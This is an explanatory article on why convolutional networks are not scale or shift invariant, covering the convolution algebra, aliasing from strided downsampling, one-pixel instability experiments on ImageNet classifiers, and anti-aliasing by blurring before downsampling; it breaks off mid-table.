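# Why convolutional networks are not scale invariant, and what rescaling does to image classifiers

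## What scale invariance means and why convolution does not provide it

A convolutional neural network classifies images by sliding small grids of learned weights across them, layer after layer. A classifier is scale invariant if its output stays the same when the object or the image becomes larger or smaller. The design of a convolutional network does not guarantee this property. A network can label a dog correctly when the dog fills the frame and incorrectly when it is farther away, and it can give different answers for the same photograph at two resolutions.

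Objects in photographs vary in size as commonly as in position, because the size of an object's image depends on its distance from the camera. Changes of size are also harder to remove beforehand. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) point out in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* that an observer can turn to centre an object in view but cannot keep every object at the same distance.

### The parts of a convolutional classifier

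A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A *filter*, or kernel, is a small grid of weights, often three by three or five by five. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the *feature map*, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. One layer computes many feature maps, each with its own filter. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled examples to reduce the network's errors.

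The network adds a constant, the bias, to each sum and then applies a *nonlinearity*, a fixed function that acts on every value separately. The usual one, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a negative bias followed by ReLU works as a threshold. The next layer takes these feature maps as input, so it can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. The *receptive field* of a value is the patch of the original image that can influence it. Two successive layers of three-by-three filters give a receptive field of five by five pixels, and further layers widen it.

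*Stride* is the step between the positions at which the network applies a filter. A stride of two skips every other position in each direction and leaves a feature map with a quarter as many values. *Pooling* replaces each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average, and usually also has a stride above one. Both operations are forms of *downsampling*, a reduction in the number of positions. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) counts five steps with a stride of two in each of the widely used VGG and ResNet designs. These five halvings reduce an input 224 pixels wide to a feature map 7 positions wide.

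At the end, many networks apply *global average pooling*, which averages each feature map over all its positions. This leaves one number per feature and no record of where the feature occurred. A *final linear layer* then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction is correct.

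### ImageNet and its crops

Most experiments on rescaling use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. The photographs come in many sizes, but the networks usually take a square input of 224 by 224 pixels, so the photographs must first be converted to that size.

The standard training procedure is the *random resized crop*, which cuts out a region of random size and position and resizes it to the fixed square. It chooses a new region each time the photograph is used. Azulay and Weiss (2018) observe in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network thus receives the same photograph at many shifts and magnifications, and that one would expect it to learn to ignore both. In testing, the usual practice is to resize the whole photograph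 and keep a square from its centre, which gives objects a different typical size than the training crops do.

### Invariance and equivariance

Two properties need separate names. Write T for a change to the image, such as a shift or an enlargement, and Λ for the computation that turns an image f into features. Λ is *invariant* to T if

Λ(Tf) = Λ(f) for every image f.

It is *equivariant* if there is a matching change T′ of the features, the same for all images, such that

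Λ(Tf) = T′(Λf) for every image f.

If Λ is equivariant, we can compute the changed image's features from the original's without running the network again. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the features unchanged. When the change is an enlargement, the two properties are called scale invariance and scale equivariance. Jansson and Lindeberg, who come from an older tradition in computer vision, use the term "scale covariance" for scale equivariance.

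They also warn that the literature has used "scale invariance" for something weaker, the ability to process objects of varying sizes. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a network trained on dogs of every size may classify most of them correctly even though its internal scores change with size. Nothing then guarantees its behaviour at sizes outside the training range.

Convolution is equivariant to shifts. In the notation of sums, the convolution of an image f with a filter w is (f ∗ w)(x) = Σ f(x − u) w(u), where x is a position and the sum runs over the positions u in the filter. (Most software omits the minus sign, which only mirrors the filter.) Let g(x) = f(x − d) be the image shifted by d. Then

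(g ∗ w)(x) = Σ f(x − d − u) w(u)
= (f ∗ w)(x − d).

Shifting the image by d shifts its feature map by the same d. The nonlinearity preserves this equivariance because it treats all positions alike. Global average pooling then converts equivariance into invariance, since moving a map's values around does not change their average. Ignoring border effects, a network in which every stride equals one would give the same output wherever the object appeared. Azulay and Weiss stress that this holds even for patterns unlike anything in the training set.

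### What enlargement does to a convolution

The same calculation for enlargement comes out differently. Treat the image as a continuous function on the plane and let fₛ(x) = f(x/s) be the image enlarged s times; a value of s below one shrinks it. With an integral in place of the sum,

(fₛ ∗ w)(x) = ∫ f((x − u)/s) w(u) du.

Now substitute u = st. In two dimensions an area element grows by s², so du = s² dt, and

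(fₛ ∗ w)(x) = s² ∫ f(x/s − t) w(st) dt
= s² (f ∗ v)(x/s), where v(t) = w(st).

The function v is the filter w shrunk by the factor s. So convolving the enlarged image with w gives the same result, up to a constant, as convolving the original image with v and then enlarging the output. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) gives this argument in one dimension, where the constant is s. *DEVIANT* (2022), a paper on locating objects in three dimensions from a single camera, extends it to two dimensions.

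Multiplying the shrunken filter's weights by s² makes them add up to the same total as the weights of w and removes the constant from the formula. Scale equivariance would still require the right-hand side to contain w itself, and in general it contains a different filter. A single-pixel filter is an exception because it has no extent to shrink and only multiplies each value by a weight.

The convolution causes the problem, not the nonlinearity. Sosnovik and colleagues show that applying ReLU before or after enlarging gives the same result. The same is true of adding a bias. The relation between enlarging images and shrinking filters therefore holds across a whole stack of layers, as Jansson and Lindeberg point out for their own multi-layer networks. Passing a doubled image through a network is equivalent to passing the original through a network whose filters are all half as wide. Strides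 follow the same rule because they too have a fixed length in pixels. A stride of two on the doubled image lands on the points that a stride of one would reach on the original.

An ordinary network has no such second set of filters. If the training images contain both small and large wheels, training may produce a filter for each, but nothing in the architecture links the two filters or provides filters for the sizes in between. The filter width, the number of layers and the pooling between them give a standard network what Jansson and Lindeberg call a preferred scale.

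A one-dimensional example shows this failure. Suppose a unit applies the filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a bright point with darker neighbours, to bright bars of value 1 on a background of 0. A bias of −1.5 followed by ReLU gives the unit a threshold of 1.5.

| Width of bar | Input | Filter output | Peak | Peak after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
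| 2 pixels | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 −1 1 1 −1 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 pixels | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 −1 1 0 1 −1 0 | 1 | 0 |

The unit responds to the thin bar but not to the other two. Shifting the thin bar shifts the response with it, but a bar twice as wide is a different pattern to this filter. The derivation also explains the zero at the middle of the three-pixel bar. That value should equal the response of a filter one third as wide at the centre of the one-pixel bar. Such a filter fits entirely inside the bar, where its positive and negative weights cancel.

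To detect the wide bar, the network would need a filter three times as wide, with three weights of −1/3, then three of 2/3, then three of −1/3. This filter's peak response to the three-pixel bar is 2, the same as the original filter's peak response to the thin bar. Its peak response to the thin bar is only 2/3, which is below the threshold, so the network needs both filters to detect both bars.

*Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same failure in two dimensions with a filter that matches a small plus sign. The filter still finds the plus sign after a shift, but when the plus sign doubles in size, the response is zero where a detection should appear. The paper concludes that a network has to learn different filters for different scales.

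### Sampling and aliasing

So far the calculation has treated images as continuous, with an output at every position. Real images are brightness values sampled on a grid, and downsampling makes the grid coarser as the signal passes through the network. Sampling causes a second problem, separate from the size of the filters.

Sampling preserves a regular pattern of stripes only if the samples are dense enough to register both the light and the dark part of each cycle. According to the Shannon–Nyquist theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A given grid can therefore represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Detail too fine for the grid appears as coarse structure that was never in the scene, an error known as *aliasing*. Zhang's example is the wheel in a film that seems to turn backwards because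 the camera takes too few frames per second.

The same effect occurs in a row of pixels. The pattern 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 has a bright pixel at every third place. Keeping only every second value gives 1 0 0 1 0 0, which looks like the same pattern, but each sample now stands for two pixels, so the bright points appear to be six pixels apart. The finer pattern 1 0 1 0 1 0 is distorted more, becoming solid white or solid black depending on whether the sampling starts at the first pixel or the second. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before sampling, which removes the detail that is too fine for the coarse grid to represent.

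Strides in a network sample feature maps in the same way. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector that fires only when some part of an object lies exactly at the centre of its receptive field. With a stride of one, the detector fires once wherever the part is, so the sum over the feature map stays constant. With a stride of two, it fires only when the part is centred on an even pixel, so a one-pixel shift changes the sum and therefore the output of global average pooling. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total stride. Azulay and Weiss put that total at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large network from the mid-2010s, so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 of the possible two-dimensional shifts.

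A feature map can escape this if it is smooth enough. Azulay and Weiss call a map *shiftable*, a term from earlier work on image filters, when linear interpolation from the sampled positions recovers the values in between:

r(x) = Σ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where r(x) is the response at position x, the xᵢ are the sampled positions and B is a fixed interpolation function. By the sampling theorem this holds if the map contains nothing above the Nyquist limit of its grid. Summing both sides over all x shows that the sum over the samples is a fixed multiple of the sum over every position. Since a shift leaves the latter unchanged, it leaves the former unchanged too, and global average pooling is again invariant to shifts.

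Rescaling an image causes two problems on the sampling grid. First, it moves the parts of an object by different amounts. If a picture 224 pixels wide grows by one per cent about its centre, the middle stays put while points at the left and right edges move by about 1.1 pixels. Even a very slight enlargement therefore acts on the network as a collection of small local shifts, and a coarse grid handles shifts of about a pixel badly. Second, rescaling changes spatial frequencies. Shrinking an object to half its width doubles the number of stripes per pixel on its surface, so a texture that the grid could represent at one size may be too fine for the grid at another.

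### Object rescaling, resolution change and lost detail

"Changing the scale" can mean several different operations. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image contains a dog 120 pixels wide.

In *object rescaling*, the dog changes size within a canvas of fixed size. It might shrink to 60 pixels wide, with more background or a plain border around it. In a *resolution change*, the whole input is resized. If the image goes from 224 to 112 pixels across, the dog may also end up 60 pixels wide, but it still takes up the same share of the frame. The apparent object size, which is the dog's extent in pixels in the input the network receives, is 60 in both cases, so a filter in the first layer is applied to much the same image of the dog.

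Global average pooling responds differently to a larger object than to a higher image resolution. Suppose a detector had overcome the problem of filter size, so that its feature map grew and shrank with the object. If the dog doubles in width and height on a fixed canvas, the response covers four times the area and the global average rises fourfold. If the resolution of the whole image doubles instead, the map also has four times as many positions, so the average stays the same. Shifting the dog does not cause this problem. Scale-equivariant layers followed by global average pooling would therefore still not be invariant to object rescaling. Taking the maximum over positions would avoid the problem, and Sosnovik and colleagues list it as one way to make an equivariant network invariant.

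Third, shrinking a digital image discards detail that enlarging it cannot restore. If a dog 120 pixels wide is shrunk to 30 pixels and enlarged to 120 again, it returns to its original size, but its fur is blurred. The formula for enlargement omits this loss because it assumes a continuous image, which can be shrunk and enlarged again without losing detail. When a classifier fails on a shrunken photograph, its filters may be the wrong size or the detail it needs may be gone, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two causes. Interpolation also adds artifacts. For this reason, Altstidl and colleagues drew some of their test images, a set of emojis, from vector graphics, which a computer can render at any size.

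Lost detail also limits how much scale invariance we should expect of a classifier. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that a network that treats fine and coarse scales alike is a workable way to get full invariance over scale factors of 100 or more, which occur in natural images. A very distant object covers so few pixels that recognising it may require entirely different evidence from recognising it up close.

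### The early expectation

Researchers have hoped that such networks would tolerate changes of size since the design was first proposed. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a network modelled on the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual system. It alternated layers of S-cells and C-cells. The S-cells matched a shared pattern at every position, as a convolutional filter does. Each C-cell responded strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood did, roughly as pooling does today. Fukushima also cited recordings from monkeys in which some cells in a higher visual area responded to complicated shapes largely regardless of position or size, and he supposed that the top of his network would behave the same way.

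Fukushima simulated a version with seven layers and an input of 16 by 16 points. He trained it on the digits 0 to 4, presenting each one 20 times at random positions and without labels. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one cell in the last layer. The digit's position did not affect this response, and he wrote that "a slight change of the shape or the size of the stimulus pattern" did not affect it either.

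The mechanism makes the claim plausible for small enlargements, which displace each part of a digit only a little, because the C-cells tolerate small displacements at every stage. But as Fukushima himself explained, when the relative positions of the parts change too much, the S-cell that detects their combination stops responding. Making the cells more tolerant would have made them worse at telling similar patterns apart. His evidence on size was a handful of distorted digits that the network recognised, and he did not measure the range of sizes it could handle. Tolerance of small changes is consistent with the algebra of enlargement, under which a fixed filter must fail if the enlargement is large enough.

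Despite these qualifications, many people continued to believe that convolution and pooling make a network insensitive to shifts, rescalings and small deformations. Azulay and Weiss trace this belief to Fukushima. When they tested networks trained on ImageNet, they found that enlarging an object by even a single pixel sometimes changed the predicted class.

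## Enlarging an object by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss measured how often the class changes in this way. In the final version of their paper, published in 2019, they altered ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and compared each network's predictions before and after.

### Six networks and four protocols

The experiment used six networks pretrained on ImageNet. VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the software package Keras, and a second VGG16, a second ResNet50 and DenseNet121 came from another package, PyTorch. Each network classified 1,000 randomly chosen photographs under four protocols, each of which turned a photograph into a pair of nearly identical inputs.

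The crop protocol takes a random resized crop, as in training, and makes the second image by moving the cropped square one pixel diagonally. The black-border protocol keeps the whole photograph. It shrinks the photograph until the shorter side is 100 pixels, places it at a random position on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then moves it by one pixel. A variant fills the black area with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph, which removes the sharp edge around it. The enlargement protocol keeps the small photograph in the same place on the black canvas and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

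Cropping can remove part of the scene, and the two crops differ slightly along their borders. Embedding keeps the entire photograph in both images but surrounds it with an unusual border. Azulay and Weiss judged the difference within each pair imperceptible to a person in all four cases. In the enlargement protocol, the whole photograph grows by one pixel, so an object half as wide as the photograph grows by only half a pixel.

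They measured instability in two ways. The first was the probability that the top class changes between the two images. Such a change could be trivial if two classes were almost tied, so they also measured the mean absolute change, which is how much the probability of the first image's top class rises or falls in the second image, averaged over all images.

### How often the prediction changes

The published table compares the two packages on two of the protocols, both of which shift the image. The values below are for the PyTorch networks, with the Keras values in parentheses.

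| Measure | Protocol | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the top class changes | Crop | 0.062 (0.05) | 0.061 (0.14) | 0.068 |
| Probability that the top class changes | Black border | 0.18 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.29) | 0.19 |
| Mean absolute change | Crop | 0.038 (0.027) | 0.04 (0.058) | 0.045 |
| Mean absolute change | Black border | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.086 (0.093) | 0.079 |

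The predicted label changed most often for the Keras version of ResNet50, at 29% of the photographs on a black canvas. The mean absolute change in the probability of the leading class was 0.093. Even if all of that came from the photographs whose label changed, the average change among them would be only about 0.32. Some individual examples in the paper show much larger changes.

The table gives little evidence that newer designs are always less stable than VGG16. With 1,000 images, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the three PyTorch networks are indistinguishable on the black canvas. The two Keras networks in the table differ clearly, at 11% and 29%. The two versions of ResNet50 also differ, so networks with the same architecture name can have different rates.

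Azulay and Weiss embedded pictures of different sizes in a canvas and measured how often shifting or enlarging the picture by one pixel changed a network's prediction. When the picture was close to 220 pixels, nearly filling the canvas, the prediction changed about 10% of the time. When it was close to 100 pixels, the prediction changed about 30% of the time for the more modern networks, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2.

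Azulay and Weiss attribute this rise to the training photographs, in which objects have typical sizes that the small pictures do not match. Lost detail may also contribute by lowering the network's confidence. A picture 100 pixels square has about a fifth as many pixels as one 224 pixels square, and a smaller change to the image can alter a low-confidence prediction. In Azulay and Weiss's data, low-confidence predictions were less stable, although confidence predicted instability less well than resemblance to the training images did.

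Every image received the same kind of one-pixel change, fixed in advance. The rates therefore don't depend on searching for an alteration that will fool the network on a particular image, as an attacker does in research on adversarial examples.

### Full and partial invariance

One objection is that these networks never saw a small photograph on a black canvas during training, so their instability on such inputs might reveal little about how they classify ordinary photographs.

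Azulay and Weiss answer by distinguishing two kinds of invariance. A *fully* translation-invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it. Their example is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum, which describes how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in an image but not where. A *partially* translation-invariant system gives the same output only if the pattern, or something similar, appeared in training. A standard classifier trained on many shifted copies of each picture may have this weaker property. Full invariance applies to every pattern, so the black canvas is a fair test of it, and the networks fail that test.

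The objection means that the 30% figure is a poor estimate of the error on ordinary photographs. But unusual borders cannot explain the whole effect, since the published table shows that between 5% and 14% of predictions still changed under the crop protocol, which has no such borders.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) ran a later experiment without borders. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, took a crop of 224 by 224, and moved the crop by one pixel. They used only photographs in which the labelled object remained visible in every possible crop. ResNet-50's predicted label changed 5.5% of the time, close to the 6.1% for the PyTorch version in the crop protocol. When they chose the most damaging one-pixel shift for each photograph instead of a random one, the label changed 13.6% of the time.

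Newer networks had lower rates, at 2.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and 2.4% for DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of images without labels. A network's features can also change even when its label does not. Shifman and Weiss used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift changed the closest match about 15% of the time.

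In their tests, allowing shifts of up to nine pixels raised the rate for ResNet-50 only from 5.5% to 8.4%. Most of the instability is already present at one pixel, which suggests that it doesn't build up gradually as the shift grows. This is to be expected if the instability depends on how the image lines up with the network's sampling grid.

### Why stride breaks shift invariance

If every layer has a stride of one, shifting the image moves a detector's responses without changing their sum. With a stride of two, global pooling adds up only every second response, so the sum can change. The table shows this for two detectors. Azulay and Weiss's part detector fires only when a part lies exactly at the centre of its receptive field, while a broader detector also responds at half strength when the part is one pixel to either side. Positions run from 0 to 8, and the network keeps the even ones.

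| Detector | Centre of the part | Full response | Values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Narrow | 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Broad | 4 | 0 0 0 ½ 1 ½ 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Broad | 5 | 0 0 0 0 ½ 1 ½ 0 0 | 0 0 ½ ½ 0 | 1 |

When the part moves from pixel 4 to pixel 5, the samples no longer include the narrow detector's response. The broad detector's samples also change, but their sum stays the same.

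Azulay and Weiss took the general condition from *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992), which introduced the term "shiftable". The paper is about wavelet transforms, which represent a signal as a sum of shifted and rescaled copies of one short wave. In its opening example, the signal matches one of these waves exactly, so a single coefficient describes it. If the signal moves by one sample, describing it takes many coefficients, including some for waves of other sizes. Simoncelli and colleagues concluded that a system with subsampling cannot be literally invariant to shifts, but can keep enough samples to recover the response at every position between them.

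For a map with this property, a shift leaves the pooled sum unchanged. Let r(x) be the response at position x, xᵢ the positions that the network keeps, and B the fixed interpolation function. Summing the interpolation formula over all x and changing the order of summation gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)
= Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)
= K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the sum of B over all positions. Shifting B along the grid does not change this sum, so K is the same for every sample, and the sum over the kept positions does not change either.

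Shiftability is sufficient for this result but not necessary. With a stride of two, a one-pixel shift leaves the pooled sum unchanged whenever the values at even positions and the values at odd positions have the same total. The broad detector meets this condition even though its response contains frequencies too high for the coarse grid. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) gives another example, the signal 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2 with zeros on both sides, where neighbouring values come in equal pairs. Keeping every second value yields 2 3 1 2 both before and after a one-pixel shift. The paper calls this property local homogeneity and notes that pooling increases it by making neighbouring values more alike.

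Without such a property, exact invariance holds only for shifts that move the image by a whole number of steps on the final grid. In ResNet-50, five halvings reduce the grid from 224 positions to 7 along each side, a factor of 32, so invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or one in 1,024 of all whole-pixel shifts.

The factor of 60 that Azulay and Weiss give for InceptionResNetV2 appears to be a mistake. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the network, describes an input 299 pixels wide and feature maps 35, 17 and finally 8 positions wide. The total reduction is about 37-fold, but some of it comes from filters that trim the borders without skipping positions. The sizes fit five halvings, which again make a factor of 32. The share of shifts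 with an exact guarantee is therefore about one in 1,000 instead of one in 3,600, which does not affect the argument.

Azulay and Weiss also tested the role of stride directly by training two similar networks, one with downsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels square. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%. The architecture alone made the network without downsampling fully invariant to shifts in their sense, even for shrunken pictures on a black background at sizes it had never seen in training. Removing downsampling requires more computation, because every layer must process as many positions as the original image has, and Azulay and Weiss did not consider this feasible for larger images.

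### How instability grows with depth

If downsampling causes the instability, the instability should increase from layer to layer. Zhang observed this increase in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. For every possible shift, he compared the feature map of the shifted image with a shifted copy of the original feature map. Pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other, so no information was lost at the borders. The two maps matched exactly up to the first downsampling. After that, they matched only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further downsampling doubled this multiple.

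To measure the effect on classification, Azulay and Weiss took three trained networks and fitted new classifiers to the features at various depths. They then applied the one-pixel shift of the crop protocol. For classifiers fitted to early layers, the predicted class changed less than 5% of the time. Both this rate and the mean absolute change in probability rose with depth.

Differences in classifier strength could explain part of the rise in the mean absolute change, but the low rate of changed answers in early layers is hard to explain this way. Early features are usually less useful for recognising objects, so classifiers that use them tend to be weaker. A weak classifier gives low probabilities, which leave less room for large changes. But it should also have more near-ties, which would make its top class change more often.

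The rise comes partly from accumulated stride and partly from the nonlinearities, which add fine detail to the feature maps. ReLU, for example, sets all negative values to zero, and this creates corners containing high frequencies that were absent before. A feature map that was smooth enough for its grid can therefore become too detailed for it.

Azulay and Weiss make this precise with an equivalence. Suppose that a network keeps every s-th value of a map a, so that the coarse map is b(n) = a(sn), and then applies a filter w. The result at position n is

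Σ w(u) b(n − u) = Σ w(u) a(sn − su).

The right-hand side is the result of leaving a at full resolution, spacing the filter's weights s pixels apart, and reading the output at position sn. Applying a nonlinearity preserves the equivalence because it acts on each value separately, and the same step applies to any number of further layers. Every later layer therefore has a full-resolution counterpart, and the network computes only every s-th value of it. If that counterpart contains frequencies above the Nyquist limit of the coarse grid, the layer is not shiftable.

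In a purely linear network, blurring the image once at the start would prevent the problem at every depth. In a network with nonlinearities, even blurring before each downsampling step does not guarantee shiftability in later layers.

The paper's pictures of feature maps are consistent with this account. In VGG16, the final response to a moving object is blurred, and its sum stays roughly constant in the example shown. The two more modern networks have sharper responses, and their last layer responds clearly to the object in one position but not at all in another.

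### From shifts to enlargement

The theory of shifts applies to a one-pixel enlargement because the enlargement is nearly a collection of small local shifts. If a picture 100 pixels square grows to 101 pixels square and its top-left corner stays in place, a part at horizontal position x moves sideways by x/100 of a pixel, so no part moves sideways by more than one pixel. The same holds vertically. A part 10 pixels wide widens by only a tenth of a pixel, so most parts move by more than they grow.

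Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to this situation. They divide the image into regions and let each region move by its own amount. If a feature map is shiftable, and a detector's response and receptive field stay inside one region, the detector responds as though the whole image had moved by that region's amount. Its contribution to the pooled sum therefore does not change, and neither does the total over all regions.

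The narrow part detector again shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a car has one wheel centred at pixel 10 and the other at pixel 90. With a stride of two, the detector finds both, and the pooled sum is 2. The enlargement moves the left wheel by a tenth of a pixel and the right wheel by nine tenths. Rounded to whole pixels, the wheels are now at 10 and 91, so the detector misses the right one and the sum falls to 1. A broad detector would still give a sum of 2. Enlarging the car by one per cent has therefore halved the evidence for wheels in a classifier that relies on the narrow detector.

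In practice the movements are fractions of a pixel, and a network can be invariant to every whole-pixel shift and still fail for fractional ones. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports such a case for a small vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The ordinary version kept its prediction under 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts. A version designed for whole-pixel shifts kept its prediction under 100% of them, but under only 87.5% of half-pixel shifts. Equal totals on even and odd positions, or a stride of one throughout, would therefore not guarantee stability under a one-pixel enlargement.

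The extended proof is also only approximate for a real enlargement, which moves neighbouring points by slightly different amounts. Across a receptive field 10 pixels wide, the movements differ by a tenth of a pixel, so treating them as equal introduces little error. A unit deep in the network may have a receptive field that covers the whole picture. The movements within that field differ by up to a full pixel, and the field does not fit inside any single region. For such units, the proof gives a reason to expect aliasing to cause problems, but it does not establish that a shiftable map would be exactly invariant.

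Aliasing can therefore explain abrupt jumps in a network's output, but not a steady decline as an object's size changes greatly. This is an inference, since Azulay and Weiss did not separate the two effects experimentally. Doubling a picture's width takes about 70 enlargements of one per cent. If every feature map were shiftable, each enlargement would change the pooled features only slightly, and the correct class's probability would change smoothly with size. The probability could still fall, because by the end a part 10 pixels wide would have grown to 20, and a filter that matched it at the start would be only half as wide as needed.

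Simoncelli and colleagues defined shiftability in scale as a separate requirement from shiftability in position. Filters of a few sizes are shiftable in scale if one can interpolate between their responses to get the response of a filter of any size in between. This requires filters that are rescaled copies of one another, and an ordinary convolutional network has no such set.

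## Blurring feature maps before downsampling

If aliasing makes predictions jump when an image shifts or grows by one pixel, blurring the feature maps before each downsampling step should make the jumps less frequent. Zhang tested this by adding a blur to standard networks and retraining them.

Some early convolutional networks blurred feature maps when they downsampled, because they used average pooling, and averaging over a window is a simple blur. Max-pooling later replaced average pooling because it gave more accurate classifiers. A network can use both blurring and max-pooling, although researchers came to see them as alternatives.

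### Splitting max-pooling into two steps

Max-pooling with a stride of two is the same as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second value. Only the second step breaks equivariance to shifts. Zhang's method puts a blur between the two steps. In his example, the signal repeats beyond its ends, the pooling window is two values wide, and the blur has weights (1, 2, 1) divided by 4.

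| Step | Original signal | Signal shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value, no blur | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Every second value, after the blur | .5 1 .5 1 | .75 .75 .75 .75 |

Without the blur, the shift doubles the sum of the output from 2 to 4. With the blur, the individual values still change, but the sum is 3 both times.

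The equal sums are no accident. Let a(m) be the map before blurring and w the blur weights. The blurred value at position n is Σ a(m) w(n − m), summed over m, so the values at even positions add up to

Σₙ Σₘ a(m) w(2n − m) = Σₘ a(m) Σₙ w(2n − m).

The inner sum covers every second weight of the filter. For (1, 2, 1)/4, this sum is one half whether it includes the middle weight or the two outer ones, so each value of the map contributes half of itself to the total on either grid. Global average pooling at this point would therefore be exactly invariant to one-pixel shifts, as it was with the broad part detector.

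Zhang tried three filters:

- Rect-2, with weights (1, 1)
- Tri-3, with weights (1, 2, 1)
- Bin-5, with weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)

All three share the property of equal halves. In two dimensions, the blur applies the weights horizontally and vertically, then divides by their total to keep the average brightness the same. The weights are fixed in advance, so they add nothing for the network to learn.

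The same change works for a convolution with a stride of two. The network computes the convolution and the ReLU at every position, then blurs the result and keeps every second value. Zhang calls the combined blurring and sampling step BlurPool. Average pooling does not need to be split, and a stronger blur replaces it.

Computing a layer at every position takes more computation than computing it at every second one. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the widest blur filter, with seven weights, added only 12.3% to the running time of a VGG network. On ImageNet, Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet unchanged because running it at full resolution would have taken too much computation. His modified ResNet-50 therefore still downsamples once by a factor of two without blurring first.

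### Gains under shifts and under scaling

The main measure is consistency, which is how often a network gives the same class to two randomly shifted versions of one photograph. Zhang also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-P, a collection of short image sequences. Each sequence changes one photograph slightly from frame to frame, for instance by moving, rotating or scaling it. The flip rate is how often the network's top class changes between consecutive frames.

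| Blur in ResNet-50 | Consistency under shifts | Top-1 accuracy | Flip rate, shifting | Flip rate, scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.20% | 76.16% | 4.86% | 11.32% |
| Rect-2 | 89.96% | 76.81% | 4.42% | 10.61% |
| Tri-3 | 90.91% | 76.83% | 3.95% | 9.90% |
| Bin-5 | 91.31% | 77.04% | 3.78% | 9.45% |

Consistency rose by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points with the three filters. For comparison, ResNet-101 has twice as many layers as ResNet-50 but is only 0.6 points more consistent. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was surprising because blurring discards information. The other architectures Zhang tested on ImageNet also became more consistent and more accurate.

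Scaling had the highest flip rate of the four geometric changes in ImageNet-P, but the rates are hard to compare because the step sizes differ between sequences. The reductions in flip rate with Bin-5 are easier to compare, at 22% for shifting, 17% for both scaling and rotation, and 14% for tilting. The similar gains for scaling and rotation fit the idea that a slight enlargement acts as a collection of local shifts, since a small rotation also moves each part of an object slightly.

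Some of the gain comes from the network becoming less sensitive to small disturbances of any kind, which also makes it change its answer less often when the image is slightly enlarged. Blurring averages out random noise, and flip rates under noise fell by about 12%, although noise doesn't move anything in the image. Even with the strongest filter, five sixths of the flips under scaling remained.

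Blurring can improve consistency even when a network is trained on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, training with random shifts raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 96.6%. Adding Bin-5 raised it to 98.4% but lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, starting from Bin-5, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct answers on the training images, and apparently the network didn't need to keep its blur to get them right.

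### A nonlinearity after the blur

Azulay and Weiss ran their one-pixel tests on three ImageNet networks with Zhang's Bin-5 blur. When they placed a shrunken photograph on a larger canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks on a black canvas. Under the crop protocol, the blurred networks were stable on photographs that resembled the training images, but a one-pixel shift still changed up to 20% of predictions on unusual photographs.

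The blur equalises the sums when the feature map is sampled, but the next ReLU can make them unequal again. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single bright point. The table shows the result of applying Bin-5 without dividing by the total of its weights, keeping every second value, and then applying a ReLU with a bias of −5.

| Step | Point at position 3 | Point at position 2 | Sums |
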